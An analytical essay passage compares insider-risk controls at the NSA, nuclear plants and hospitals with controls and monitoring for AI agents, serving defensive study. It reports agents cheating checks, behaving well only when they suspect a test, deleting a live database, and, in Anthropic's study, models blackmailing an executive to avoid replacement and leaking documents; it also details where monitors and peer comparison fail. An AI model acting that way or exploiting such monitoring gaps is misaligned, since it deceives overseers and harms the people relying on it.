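It should also keep the approving instance away from the shared file. The approver needs the proposed deletions and the rules, but not a list of what other instances got past earlier checks. Starting with a new instance also helps. When a new agent took over with only its predecessor's notes, 39% cheated on the next problem if the predecessor had seen an accepted cheat, against 32% if it had not. The gap was much larger within a single conversation. But separating the instances makes it harder for them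 to learn from one another, which is why they share a record. Vaid suggests marking work as accepted only after it passes hidden tests, which would let instances share honest work with less risk of spreading a cheat.

### Choosing the second party

A second agent costs far less than a second administrator and can work at night, so expense is much less of an obstacle than it was for the NSA's rule. Finding a second party that notices what the first one misses is harder.

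| Second party | When it fails along with the first agent | What it is good for |
|---|---|---|
| Another instance of the same model | Often, especially on misleading or hostile input | Catching slips, if it reviews from a fresh start |
| Another developer's model | Less often, but still far more than independence would predict | Screening many actions at low cost |
| A fixed software rule | When the author of the rule didn't foresee the action | Limits on amounts, destinations and deletions |
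| A person | When the person relies on the agent's explanation or approves without reading | Rare actions that nobody can undo |

A fixed rule is the only one of the four that persuasive wording can't affect. If the database blocks any deletion of more than 100 records without an employee's approval, an instruction hidden in a customer's address can't change that. But the rule covers only what its author thought of, so it may not prevent an agent from overwriting the records with blanks.

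A human reviewer has different knowledge from a classifier and can telephone the customer, but this independence helps little if the reviewer seldom objects. In Anthropic's test of dangerous commands, paid testers refused 13.6% of them, while the company's automated classifier blocked 89%. If such a tester reviewed whatever the classifier let through, and their misses were independent, 9.5% of dangerous commands would pass both. With a second, equally good classifier in place of the tester, 7.1% would pass both, even if the two classifiers' misses had a correlation of 0.6. The testers saw mostly harmless requests, and people who approve many of those tend to stop reading them. An employee who saw only a few serious requests a week, and caught 90% of the dangerous ones, would reduce the share that passes both checks to 1.1%.

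The retailer can measure how often its two agents miss the same mistakes, which the NSA could hardly do with its administrators. The retailer could plant 1,000 harmful deletions in a copy of the database and count how many each agent misses and how many both miss. If each misses 100 and both miss 64, the correlation between their misses is 0.6, and the retailer should look for a different checker. The result would hold only for the kinds of mistake it planted.

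Snowden's case also suggests two precautions for the second party. The approver should inspect the records directly, because the colleague who asked about the full drive heard only Snowden's account of it. The proposing agent must also have no access to the approver's credentials. An agent that found an approver's token, as the PocketOS agent found a Railway token, could approve its own deletions, and the database would still record two parties.

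## Short-term workers at nuclear power plants

The NSA applied its two-person rule to administrators it had already cleared, but a nuclear power plant has to decide within a few weeks whether to admit each of hundreds of newcomers. A US reactor shuts down every 18 to 24 months so that workers can replace part of its fuel and do maintenance that they can't do while it runs. Contract firms send welders, electricians and scaffolders for this outage, and many of them move on to another plant's outage when the reactor restarts. Some work in *vital areas*, which hold equipment whose failure could lead to a release of radiation.

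The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses US reactors, sets the checks in a rule called 10 CFR 73.56. The current text is *Personnel access authorization requirements for nuclear power plants* in the eCFR, the government's online edition of its regulations. The rule makes no exception for short contracts. It covers everyone who will enter without an escort. It also covers people who never visit but could affect the plant's safety electronically, which is how an AI agent would affect it.

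### Checks before entry

The applicant first signs a consent form and discloses their history. The plant validates their Social Security number and compares their fingerprints with official records. It then asks about the past three years of work and contacts every employer from the most recent year, however brief the job. If an employer doesn't answer within three business days, the plant must record this and find another source. It also examines the applicant's credit history.

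Two of these requirements are stricter than the checks in earlier cases. Opexus looked back only seven years, whereas a nuclear plant must evaluate an applicant's entire criminal record. Snowden's investigators relied on his mother and his girlfriend for character references, but a nuclear plant can't use close relatives or anyone who lives with the applicant.

New applicants also take a standardised psychological test. A psychologist or psychiatrist decides beforehand which scores lead to an interview, but people in the most sensitive jobs, such as reactor operators and network administrators, have an interview whatever they score. A separate rule, 10 CFR Part 26, requires drug and alcohol testing before access and at random afterwards.

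A *reviewing official* at the plant then weighs the whole file. The official can refuse an applicant as soon as one disqualifying fact turns up, but can't admit a new applicant until every check is complete. A contract firm may collect the information, but only the plant can grant access.

A worker cleared to enter the site can enter a vital area only if they are on that area's list of people who still need to go there for their work. The manager who directs that work must approve the list again at least every 31 days. An outage may end before the first re-approval is due, so the plant has to remove short-term workers from the list as their jobs finish.

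### Escorts, observation and removal

Someone who hasn't been through these checks can come in with an escort. Under the physical security rule, 10 CFR 73.55, the escort needs clearance for every area on the visit and a quick way to call security. The escort must also know what work the visitor is there to do, or they could watch the visitor close the wrong valve without noticing the mistake.

Good behaviour under escort doesn't count towards clearance. It isn't on the rule's list of things to check, and visitors who know they are being watched have every reason to behave. If another plant has refused someone, they can't enter, even with an escort, until they have completed the full process for new applicants. Escorts are for people the plant knows too little about, and under the rule an escort isn't an adequate safeguard against someone with a known problem.

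Everyone with unescorted access must report worrying behaviour by others, and takes a course and an exam on what to look for. If a report gives the reviewing official reason to doubt someone, the official must withdraw that person's access during the investigation. Reporting presumably works less well during an outage, because colleagues who met a contractor last week don't know how that contractor normally behaves.

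Workers must also report their own arrests, and the official must reassess the worker the same day. If a worker does not report an arrest, the plant may not find out until it next updates the worker's criminal record, which it must do every five years, or every three for sensitive jobs. The plant must also end a worker's access if no approved programme has covered the worker for more than 30 days.

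### Records that follow the worker

A welder who works at four plants in a year would spend much of it waiting if each plant screened them from scratch. The plants therefore share files through the Personnel Access Data System (PADS). Areva's *Nuclear Measurement plays an important role in Nuclear Power Plant staffing* (2010) reports that all 104 US plants used it at the time. The plants also sign an agreement to follow common screening rules, which the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade group, sets out (NEI 2014). A plant can then rely on what another has found, and how much of the screening it must repeat depends on how long the worker has been without access.

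| Time since the worker last held access, if it ended on good terms | What the next plant must do under 73.56 |
|---|---|
| Up to 30 days | Obtain consent, a personal history and proof of identity |
| 31 to 365 days | Investigate the worker's background again, but it may finish checking employers after restoring access |
| More than a year but less than three | Check employment since access ended, and repeat the psychological assessment |
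| Three years or more | Treat the worker as a new applicant |

In the second row, the plant has five business days after restoring access to finish the employer checks. It can take five more if the delay isn't its fault and it knows of nothing disqualifying. A returning worker with a good record can therefore start before the plant has checked what they did while away, and could work half of a four-week outage before the checks are finished.

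If a plant learns something that casts doubt on a worker, it must, on the same day, tell the reviewing official at any other plant where that person has access. A denial of access goes into the shared data, where the next plant will find it. The worker can ask for the reasons and an independent review, but has no access in the meantime. Under the rule, a plant that suspends someone only because a check is running late can't report the suspension as a denial, and it must remove any link to the suspension from the person's record once the check comes back clean.

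The system depends on whoever controls the database. In 2018 the owner of Florida Power & Light left NEI and lost access to PADS. Courthouse News reported that the utility sued on 2 February, five days before a scheduled outage at its St. Lucie plant, and said it could no longer screen the extra workers efficiently. A judge ruled for NEI, according to a news report that the forum user hamsamich copied in *Nuclear Trade Group Gets Quick Win In Database Access Suit*.

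### What the tests and an audit found

The best figures come from drug and alcohol testing. NRC's *Modernizing Security Requirements* (2026), a proposed rule, reports from about 35 years of results that contractors test positive two to three times as often as plant employees. Unlike CERT's counts, these are rates, so the difference doesn't simply reflect the number of contractors. But drug and alcohol use is a poor guide to who would sabotage a reactor, and some of the gap may exist because employees who tested positive in earlier years have already left.

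A worker who applies for access knows that a drug test is coming and can prepare for it. Each year, between 25% and 30% of drug-testing violations are detected attempts to cheat the test, usually with urine that isn't the donor's own, such as a synthetic product. Random tests are harder to prepare for, but short-term workers seldom get one. The number of random tests a plant runs each year must equal at least half its workforce, so if the plant spreads them evenly, a contractor on site for four weeks has about a 4% chance of being tested.

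The laboratories make mistakes too. Plants have to send them samples with known contents, disguised as workers' specimens and mixed in with the real ones. Every year these samples expose faults, such as staff not following procedures or incorrectly mixed chemicals. Most plants use the same few laboratories, so one fault can affect many plants at once.

The best-known failure is the case of Sharif Mobley, who worked at six US plants between 2002 and 2008 and was under arrest in Yemen by 2010 as a suspected member of al-Qaeda. After his arrest, the NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of NRC's Oversight of the Access Authorization Program* examined the controls. It recommended that the NRC get direct access to PADS and ensure that training in behavioural observation covers signs of terrorist intent. Mobley may have changed after he left his last plant, so the case doesn't show that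 the checks missed something they should have found. But shared records could only have passed on what some plant had already noticed.

### A rule under revision

The checks described above still applied in early December 2026, but the NRC is changing them. An executive order of May 2025 told it to revise its regulations. The first major change to reactor rules under that order concerned the licensing of reactor designs (gHale, 2026, *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK'd*). The NRC published its security proposal in June 2026, and Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026) gives 12 January 2027 as the planned date for the final security rule.

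The proposal would let plants collect saliva for any drug test, under direct observation, which would make substitution much harder. It would halve the random testing rate for most plant employees but leave it unchanged for contractors. Plants would no longer have to repeat credit checks, and they would audit contractors' screening services every two years instead of every year. A plant could check criminal records less often if it joined an FBI service that sends an alert when someone on its list is arrested. Such alerts seem better suited to short-term workers, since a five-year update is of little use to a plant that employs someone for a month.

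Builders of new reactors could also escort construction workers instead of enrolling them in a drug-testing programme. The NRC allowed this at the Vogtle plant in Georgia in 2019, and it says the option would suit workers who are on site only briefly. The option would not cover contractors who need unescorted access to an operating plant during an outage.

The NRC expects the whole package to save between $561 million and $1.01 billion over 30 years. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *US Nuclear Power Plant Vulnerability to Terrorism Exacerbated by Sweeping Proposed Changes* (2026) argues that the package's real purpose is to save owners money and that it would leave plants more vulnerable to attack. The most expensive requirements in dispute concern guards, barriers and mock attacks. The changes to vetting are milder, and some, like the saliva tests, would make vetting stricter.

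### Attestation in place of identity

A plant compares fingerprints so that the person at the gate is the person it investigated. An agent's login or cryptographic key doesn't do the same job, because somebody can replace the model or edit the prompt behind the key, and the key will still work. *Attestation* addresses this by providing cryptographic evidence that a particular, unmodified program or configuration is running. Nguyen and Husain (2026), in *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)*, propose a version for agents that send requests to other organisations:

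1. The agent's own organisation records the approved model, the approved tools and a hash of the system prompt, which contains the agent's standing instructions. A hash is a short string computed from a text, and any edit to the text changes it.
2. Each request carries a signed report of the model, tools and prompt that the agent is running now.
3. The receiving organisation compares the report with the approved record and refuses the request if they differ.

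The two researchers simulated 14 kinds of attack, using agents built on five models. Without defences, secretly swapping the model always succeeded, while editing the prompt failed 27% of the time because the model refused to follow it. With attestation, both attacks failed every time. All the system's checks together, including identity and permissions, raised the share of attacks contained from 43% to 84% and added about 174 microseconds to each request.

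The retailer could easily guard against unreviewed changes to the agent's prompt by having the database check a hash of it. After any edit, the database would block the agent until an employee approved the new wording.

Attestation can establish more about an agent than a fingerprint can about a worker. A fingerprint shows that the same person has returned, but not whether they have come to hate their employer since the last check. Attestation can show that an agent's model, tools and prompt, which account for much of its behavior, have not changed. But an instruction hidden in a customer record can affect the agent's behavior without changing any of them, and Nguyen and Husain do not count that attack among those attestation can stop.

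The evidence also has to come from a trustworthy source. The simulation compared values inside a single program and didn't examine the machine it ran on, so an attacker who controlled the machine could presumably make it report values that matched the record. The simulation also checked each request only on arrival and didn't check the agents that the request reached later. A retailer that rents a model over the internet can't inspect it, so unless the developer's hardware signs a report of what it is running, the retailer has to trust the developer about which version it is using.

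### Testing in place of vetting

A plant vets workers almost entirely on their past, and a new model version has no past. The retailer can test it instead. It should decide before the test which results would rule an agent out, just as a plant's psychologist sets disqualifying scores in advance. Otherwise it will be tempted to relax the standard for a useful model that narrowly fails. It should also check the program that grades the tests by mixing in runs where it knows the agent cheated, much as plants check their laboratories.

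Repeat checks should be timed differently for agents than for plant workers. A plant repeats checks after a set period because a worker's circumstances can change without the plant noticing. An agent left unused for a year is still the same agent if its model, tools and prompt are unchanged, although its surroundings may have changed. If someone edits its prompt, it needs a new test immediately, however good its earlier results were.

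The main weakness of testing is that an agent may behave well only because it has recognised the test. For example, it might export customer records without permission in 1% of runs when it doesn't suspect a test, and never when it does. AISI reported in December 2026 that models often suspect they are being tested. This doesn't by itself make the results worthless, because their reliability depends on whether suspicion is more common in tests than at work.

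| Suspects a test during tests | Suspects a test at work | Failure rate in tests | Failure rate at work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 1% | 1% |
| 90% | 90% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 90% | 10% | 0.1% | 0.9% |
| 100% | 10% | 0% | 0.9% |

In the second row, the agent suspects nearly all the time that it is being tested, and the test still predicts its work correctly. In the third row, the test makes the agent look nine times safer than it is. In the last row, the test provides no information, and the 3/n bound on the failure rate would apply only to runs that the agent believed were tests.

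An operator can, however, test an agent far more often than a plant can test a welder, and under far more varied conditions. In the third row, running many tests is enough. With 3,000 runs, the retailer would have a 95% chance of seeing at least one forbidden export, which would show that the agent is capable of it. In the last row, the agent recognises the tests, so three million runs would reveal no more than three runs would. Only varying the tests can help there, by including some that the agent fails to recognise. The retailer could change the wording, the tools and the size of the database, or replay last month's real jobs on a copy. But all these variants might share a giveaway, such as customers who never reply to an email.

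The disguised laboratory samples suggest that it would be better to hide the tests in ordinary work. The retailer could add test jobs to the agent's daily queue, where they would arrive like real jobs but run on a copy of the database. This is practical for merging records but much harder for a rare job such as a migration, because there is no stream of similar jobs to hide a test in.

Hidden tests might also improve agents' conduct at work if agents behave well whenever they can't rule out a test, roughly as random drug tests deter people. But an agent that mistakes real work for a test may be more careless with it. The PocketOS agent deleted a live database after guessing that the deletion would affect only a test copy. The retailer therefore shouldn't encourage its agents to think that nothing they do is real.

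Testers also can't easily tell how often an agent suspects a test. They can search its written reasoning for remarks about being tested, but an agent may respond to the signs of a test without mentioning them. The retailer should therefore treat a clean result as a reason to begin with narrow privileges and keep its other controls in place.

### Supervision in place of an escort

The equivalent of an escort is supervised operation, in which an employee or a separate program watches the agent and can stop it. An escort can usually keep up with a worker fitting a valve, but an agent may act too fast for a supervisor to stop it in time. The supervisor therefore has to approve each risky action before the agent takes it.

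If an employee spent 30 seconds checking each of the retailer's 10,000 daily runs, it would take 83 hours a day, the work of more than ten full-time staff. The retailer could require human approval only for deletions, exports, and everything a new version of the agent does in its first days, and have a program monitor the rest.

Nuclear plants don't clear workers because they behaved well under escort, and operators of AI agents shouldn't grant an agent broad privileges on the basis of good behaviour under supervision alone. Two weeks of supervised work without problems is useful evidence about mistakes, because an agent that misreads addresses will misread them whether or not anyone is watching. It is much weaker evidence about deliberate cheating, since the agent may be able to tell that its actions need approval.

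The retailer also should not admit an agent that has failed testing just because someone will supervise it. If a version exported records without permission during testing, the retailer should keep it out until someone has fixed the problem and repeated the tests, just as a plant keeps out a worker whom another plant has refused.

### A shared file for each model version

PADS works because each worker has the same identity at every plant. The nearest equivalent for agents would be a shared file on each model version, which operators could check before granting access and update afterwards. Unlike with a public reputation registry, only member operators could add to it, under common rules about what counts as a failure. If one member found that a version deleted live databases, the others could learn of it the same day.

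A useful record describes one combination of model, prompt and tools, so each entry should list the model version and the tools, and include a hash of the prompt if members don't want to reveal its wording. Attestation would let a new member check whether its own agent matched an entry. Exact matches would be rare because many prompts would be unique to one company, so members would have to judge how far a record for a similar agent applied to theirs. They should also record "failed a test" separately from "not yet tested", as the nuclear rule separates denials from late paperwork. Otherwise every new release would look suspect for its first few weeks.

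The time scale fits AI agents less well. A plant reviews three years of a worker's employment, but a model version may be obsolete within months, so its file would be most complete just as operators stopped using that version. The file could still help with whatever carries over to later versions, such as the kinds of mistake to test for.

Members would also need a reason to report. The NRC requires US plants to share what they learn, and there are few enough plants for a single database to cover, but nobody requires a retailer to report a failure that might embarrass it. Denying access to a model would also be far more disruptive than denying it to a worker. A plant that bars one welder can usually find another, but if thousands of companies depend on a barred version of a model, they would all have to stop work or switch models at once. The developer and its customers would both press for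 a milder entry, so the people who decide what goes into the file should not work for either.

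## Travelling hospital staff and the monitoring of drugs

US nuclear plants shared files on their short-term workers, but American hospitals had no such shared file on David Kwiatkowski, a radiographer (a technician who operates imaging equipment). From late 2007, staffing agencies sent him from hospital to hospital on contracts that typically lasted 13 weeks. He often worked in cardiac catheterisation labs, where doctors thread a tube into a patient's heart and give fentanyl, a powerful opioid, for the pain.

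Kwiatkowski was not authorized to handle fentanyl. *Former Employee Of Exeter Hospital Sentenced In Connection With Widespread Hepatitis C* (2013), a press release from the US Drug Enforcement Administration, describes how he stole syringes of the drug and injected himself. He replaced them with used syringes that he had refilled with saline. He had hepatitis C, a virus that damages the liver, and knew it by June 2010. Patients who were given the saline got no pain relief, and some caught the virus.

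Kwiatkowski stole or tampered with drugs in at least eight states. Fox News' *New Hampshire hospital worker gets 39 years in hepatitis case* reports that he had worked at 18 hospitals in seven states before Exeter Hospital in New Hampshire hired him in 2011. Federal health officials advised more than 12,000 patients to get tested. Genetic tests linked his strain of hepatitis to 45 patients, 32 of them at Exeter, and to one person close to an Exeter patient. The infection contributed to the death of a patient in Kansas. He pleaded guilty to 16 charges, and in December 2013 a judge sentenced him to 39 years in prison.

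### What agencies and hospitals passed on

Several employers had caught or suspected him years earlier. The incidents below come from the Maryland Department of Health and Mental Hygiene's *Public Health Vulnerability Review* (2013), which drew on subpoenaed records from hospitals, agencies and licensing bodies.

| Date | Incident | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| December 2006 | A Michigan hospital suspends him while it investigates suspected drug theft | He quits. He later tells Maryland's licensing board that no employer has ever disciplined him |
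| May 2008 | A Pittsburgh hospital ends his contract after a colleague allegedly sees him put a fentanyl syringe down his trousers | His agency, Maxim, says its own drug tests were negative. It places him at a Maryland hospital six months later |
| February 2009 | The Maryland hospital dismisses him for forging timesheets | Maryland reissues his licence that July |
| Spring 2010 | A colleague in Arizona finds him unresponsive beside a toilet with a fentanyl syringe in it | His agency reports him, and he surrenders his Arizona licence. The national registry of radiographers takes no action |
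| Later in 2010 | That agency tells another one, Medical Solutions, that it would not rehire him | A manager at Medical Solutions approves him 35 minutes after being told. He goes to Kansas, where he infects six patients |

Hospitals paid the agencies only for successful placements, which gave the agencies a reason not to ask too many questions. The hospitals mostly confirmed only a former worker's dates of employment, because they feared defamation suits. Maryland law already protected employers who gave honest references, but nobody the reviewers interviewed had heard of it. One manager who had told colleagues that Kwiatkowski was going through the bins for used needles later described him to an agency as "very professional".

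Official checks relied on what he said about himself. The Maryland board's staff typically spent about 20 minutes on a radiographer's application and contacted past employers only if the applicant admitted to having been disciplined. The national registry apparently closed the Arizona case based on his own letter. A federal data bank collected hospitals' reports of misconduct by doctors, but it couldn't accept such reports about radiographers.

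Kwiatkowski therefore had a long and alarming track record, but no hospital that hired him had seen all of it. The department thinks a legal duty to disclose might have stopped him, which seems right for the later placements. But a hospital also needs controls that work on a thief's first placement, when there is nothing to disclose.

### Cabinets, witnesses and reconciliation

Most hospitals keep opioids in an automated dispensing cabinet, and the same rules for using it apply to a nurse who arrived that morning as to one who has worked there for twenty years. The nurse logs in with a code or fingerprint and selects the patient and the drug. The cabinet checks for a doctor's order and opens one drawer. The nurse counts what is in the drawer and enters how much they are taking. If the count doesn't match the cabinet's inventory, the nurse has to report a discrepancy, which staff must resolve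 before the next shift.

The monitoring is weakest after the drawer closes, when leftover drugs are discarded. A syringe often holds more than the patient needs, and the nurse has to discard the rest in front of a witness. In *Time and Motion Analysis of Controlled Substance Disposals*, Cu, Heintz and colleagues (2026) watched 55 disposals at a veterans' hospital in San Francisco. In 38% of them, nobody showed the witness either the label on the syringe or the amount left in it. In 80%, the person holding the drug typed in all the data. Staff who answered a survey guessed that their colleagues read the label about 78% of the time, but the witness was shown it in only 53% of disposals.

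This was a small study at one hospital, and two of its authors have applied for a patent on an automated way to monitor disposals. The staff also knew that someone was watching, which presumably made them more careful than usual. About half of the witnesses were caring for a patient when a colleague called them over. A signature under these conditions shows that two people were present, but not that the second checked anything. Some Maryland hospitals even let radiographers act as witnesses, and former colleagues thought Kwiatkowski might have used that role to get at leftover fentanyl.

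*Reconciliation* compares different systems' records of the same drug. The amount a nurse takes from the drug cabinet should equal the amount given to the patient plus the amount discarded or returned. If the cabinet shows 100 micrograms withdrawn and the patient's chart shows 75 given, somebody has to account for the other 25. The trade publication Anesthesiology News reports that one tracking system matched 94% of transactions automatically and left 6% for people to review. Late or incorrect paperwork explained roughly half of that 6%. At one New York hospital, a clinician who doesn't explain a mismatch within 72 hours loses access to the cabinets, according to *A daily audit of EHR and dispensing machines revealed documentation mistakes*, a report republished by NADDI, an association of drug-theft investigators.

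Reconciliation would have missed a swap like Kwiatkowski's. The nurse withdrew fentanyl, injected the contents of a syringe labelled fentanyl and recorded the dose, so the totals matched. Records can match even when the syringe contains something else, which a pharmacy can discover only by testing it.

Exeter discovered the outbreak because patients fell ill. *Large Outbreak of Hepatitis C Virus Associated With Drug Diversion* (2018) reports that investigators tested 1,074 of the lab's patients and then reviewed the hospital's records. Infected patients had received more fentanyl than usual during their procedures, presumably because saline hadn't relieved their pain and staff gave them further doses. Door-card records showed that Kwiatkowski had been in the building on the days when patients caught the virus. The hospital already had this evidence, but it was in separate systems that nobody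 had compared.

### Comparing newcomers with their colleagues

Monitoring software can look for changes in a person's behaviour, such as a nurse beginning to withdraw twice as much fentanyl as last year. That doesn't work for travelling staff, because a 13-week contract ends before the hospital has much of a baseline, and someone who steals from the first day makes theft part of the baseline.

Hospitals can instead compare a newcomer with colleagues doing the same work in the same weeks. Newswise's *Data from Drug-Dispensing Carts Can Lead to Identification of Drug Abusers* (2011) describes how Richard Epstein and colleagues at Thomas Jefferson University in Philadelphia did this with anaesthesia staff. Each month their system counted every person's atypical transactions, such as drugs withdrawn for a patient who had already left the operating room. If someone's count was unusually high,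 by more than two standard deviations, a person reviewed the records.

Over four years the system found two thieves whom nobody had suspected, and both eventually confessed. It also flagged one person who turned out to keep careless records. About 2% of honest people would cross the threshold each month by chance if their counts followed a normal distribution. There must therefore have been other flags, but a quick look at the records was enough to explain them. The press release gives no estimate of how many thieves the system missed.

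The comparison group has to be large enough. When the average and standard deviation include a person's own figures, nobody in a group of n can be more than (n − 1)/√n standard deviations above the average. For five people this limit is 1.79, so a thief on a team of five would never cross a threshold of two, however much they took. Leaving each person out of their own comparison group solves this. The colleagues must also do similar work, since a nurse in a cardiac lab will naturally use more fentanyl than one on a general ward.

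### How well detection software works

Knight, May and colleagues (2022), in *Detecting drug diversion in health-system data using machine learning and advanced analytics*, report a much larger study of ten hospitals. They combined data from cabinets, patient records, drug purchases, internal stock systems and staff time clocks, and trained a model to score each movement of a drug for risk. They ran it on 27.9 million past transactions by about 20,800 clinicians, including 22 nurses whom the hospitals had already caught stealing. The software flagged all 22, and its first alert came a median of 74 days before the hospital had begun to investigate.

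For a worker on a 91-day contract, 74 days would be most of the placement. But the result is weaker than it looks, because the model learned from examples that a rule had labelled "high risk" for having scores in the top 2%. Its reported accuracy of 96.3% therefore measures how well it reproduced the rule, which may or may not identify theft. Two authors worked for the company that sells the software.

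The larger problem is that Knight and colleagues counted the first alert on each thief without reporting how soon an honest nurse would have had one. Suppose the software flagged 2% of transactions at random. A nurse would have a 13% chance (0.98^100) of getting through 100 transactions without an alert, and the average clinician in the data, with about 1,340 transactions, would get about 27 alerts. Even a useless detector would have "found" nearly every thief early. The real alerts were presumably better than random, but we can't tell from the study by how much, and Knight and colleagues say they still need to measure false alarms. The saving in labour is easier to believe. Users reported that checking one clinician's records took 10 to 30 minutes with the combined data, compared with 4 to 20 hours by hand.

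This kind of software can also miss a thief entirely. Periop Leader (2026) summarises a KFF investigation of a Tennessee hospital where a nurse took leftover fentanyl for months, often daily. The hospital's AI monitoring software raised no alarm, but colleagues noticed that he was sleepy and slurring his words. In *The State of Drug Diversion* (2023), a survey by Wolters Kluwer, which sells monitoring software, 95% of respondents named tips from co-workers as a way to identify possible theft, slightly more than named automated systems. But tips help only if somebody acts on them. Exeter never gave Kwiatkowski a drug test despite "significant concerns" among his co-workers, according to AuntMinnie's *NH report slams Exeter Hospital procedures in hepatitis C outbreak*.

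### Checking an agent's actions against its job

An AI agent shows no physical warning signs, such as slurred speech, so the retailer has to rely more on records than a hospital does. But those records can be much better than a hospital's.

Reconciliation works almost the same way for AI agents. The data team gives each instance a job that lists its 4,000 records and the kinds of change it may make. The database logs every action, and a program matches each one to the job. It is a discrepancy if an instance exports records when its job was to merge them, or edits another instance's batch. The deletion at PocketOS would also have been a discrepancy, but actions that nobody can undo need to be matched before they run.

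The saline problem also arises with AI agents. An instance assigned to merge duplicate records may merge those of two different customers, and the log will show a permitted action on an assigned record. To catch this, the retailer has to compare a random sample of merged records with the originals.

Comparison with peers should work better for instances than for nurses, because the retailer can assign records at random, keeping possible duplicates together, while a hospital can't assign patients at random to make its nurses comparable. If 2% of customers have dead email addresses, each instance should clear about 80 of them, and chance alone would rarely take the number above 107. An instance that clears 300 warrants a check on its first morning, even though it has no history.

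The agent must not write the log or be able to change it. In most of the San Francisco disposals, the person holding the drug also entered the data, and an agent's summary of its own work is the same sort of evidence. Worse, in the Kwiatkowski case, Maxim gave the Maryland reviewers an email that appeared to show it had reported Kwiatkowski to the state board in 2009. It later admitted that a former regional director had fabricated the email after Kwiatkowski's arrest. The retailer's database should therefore send its log to a separate system that accepts new entries but no edits, under credentials that no agent holds. The agent shouldn't be able to read the log either, because it could then keep its own numbers close to everyone else's.

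### A hundred alarms for five bad runs

Suppose the agent exports customer data it shouldn't in five of the retailer's 10,000 daily runs. A detector catches 90% of these bad runs and wrongly flags 1% of the other 9,995. On an average day, it will catch 4.5 bad runs and flag about 100 good ones, so four or five of its roughly 104 alarms will be real.

A detector that correctly clears 99% of good runs is still wrong about 96% of the runs it flags, because good runs are much more common than bad ones. The table shows what would help, assuming a reviewer needs ten minutes per alarm.

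| Set-up | Alarms a day | Bad runs among them | Share that are real | Review time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector as described | 104 | 4.5 | 4% | 17 hours |
| It catches every bad run | 105 | 5 | 5% | 17 hours |
| It wrongly flags 0.1% instead of 1% | 14 | 4.5 | 31% | 2.4 hours |
| A second, independent detector screens the alarms | 14 | 4.1 | 29% | 2.3 hours |
| Only 500 runs have permission to export | 9 | 4.5 | 48% | 1.6 hours |

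The workload depends heavily on the false-alarm rate and barely on the share of bad runs caught. The second detector in the fourth row catches 90% of bad runs and wrongly flags 10% of good ones. Even this crude detector removes nine-tenths of the false alarms, but the two together miss 19% of bad runs, compared with 10% for the first alone.

The result in the last row doesn't require a better detector. If the retailer removes the export permission from the 9,500 runs that don't need it, the team only has to watch the other 500 for forbidden exports. Least privilege, usually seen as a way to limit damage, also makes monitoring practical.

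Seventeen hours of review a day is more than two people's full-time work. A team that had time for only 30 of the 104 alarms, and picked them at random, would find one bad run on a typical day and miss three or four. It would do better to start with the alarms where the most data could have left. Reviewers who see more than twenty false alarms for each real one may also stop reading carefully, as people do with permission prompts. Hospitals have a milder problem with false alarms. Only 20% of respondents to Wolters Kluwer's survey said that more than half of their investigations confirmed a theft.

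A false alarm about an agent does less harm, however. A hospital that wrongly suspends a nurse may damage a career, so it has to investigate first. The retailer can automatically pause every flagged run and give the job to a new instance before anyone reviews the alarm. Pausing 1% of runs would hardly slow a database clean-up, though it might be unacceptable for an agent handling customers' payments.

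### When every copy has the same fault

Peer comparison relies on most peers behaving properly. That is a reasonable assumption for nurses, who don't usually all start stealing drugs at the same time, but instances of one model may well all misbehave at the same time.

The comparison begins to fail long before every copy is faulty. Suppose each faulty instance exports 500 records and the others export none. If one instance in fifty is faulty, it is 6.9 standard deviations above the average and easy to detect. If ten are faulty, each is only 1.98 above, so a threshold of two standard deviations flags none of them. Comparing each instance with the median instead of the average would catch the faulty ones as long as they were fewer than half. If all fifty are faulty in the same way, comparing them with each other won't reveal the fault.

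Reconciliation would still catch those exports, because it compares each instance with its job and not with the other instances. But if fifty instances all merged the records of fathers and sons with the same name, reconciliation would miss the error, because merging records is part of the job. To catch it, the retailer needs answers that don't come from the agent. It could plant a few such pairs in every batch, or have an employee work through a small sample by hand before seeing what the agents did.

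Neither method will find a mistake that nobody thought to look for. At Exeter, the first sign was four people newly diagnosed with an infection, three of them patients of the same lab. The retailer's equivalent is a customer who complains that a stranger's orders have appeared in their account. If the log records which model version and prompt produced that merge, staff can check every other record changed by the same combination.

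## Experiments with insider-risk measures on AI models

Since 2025, researchers have been testing whether measures designed for human insiders, such as the controls at hospitals and nuclear plants, also restrain AI agents.

### Blackmail at a fictional company

Much of this work builds on Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), the source of the blackmail test that Martin and Mercer call contrived. Anthropic's researchers gave 16 models from several developers the job of handling email at a fictional company. In the blackmail scenario, the agent has a goal, such as promoting American interests. It learns from the emails that the company has changed direction, that an executive will soon have it replaced, and that the executive is having an affair. Nobody tells the agent to blackmail him, but Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash did so in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1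 in 79%.

The researchers also tested the threat of replacement and the goal conflict separately. Some models blackmailed Kyle to avoid replacement even when the company's plans didn't conflict with their goal. In a second scenario, some models leaked confidential documents to a competitor that shared their goal, even though nobody planned to replace them.

The usual objection is that the scenario leads the agent towards blackmail. The researchers acknowledged that it puts the affair right next to the threat and leaves few other ways to prevent the replacement. Later work at Anthropic gives this objection some support. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) suggests that Claude read the prompt as the start of a dramatic story and behaved as AIs often do in science fiction. In a related test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved less when the AI in the story was called Claude than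 when it had another name.

*Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix and colleagues, 2026), a policy memo from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, accepts that misconduct in such tests need not carry over to real work. But it goes too far in calling the risk from AI models with privileged access "functionally indistinguishable" from the risk posed by human insiders, because a rate of 96% in one constructed situation doesn't show how often that situation arises. If one in a million of the retailer's runs offered a similar opportunity, an agent that took it 96% of the time would do so about once every 104 days.

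One roughly similar incident has occurred outside the laboratory. An agent published a blog post attacking a volunteer maintainer of the software library matplotlib after he rejected its code. In *Deviant Machines*, Lemieux and Abouzeid (2026) have low confidence that the agent acted on its own, because its operator was anonymous at first.

### A channel for raising concerns

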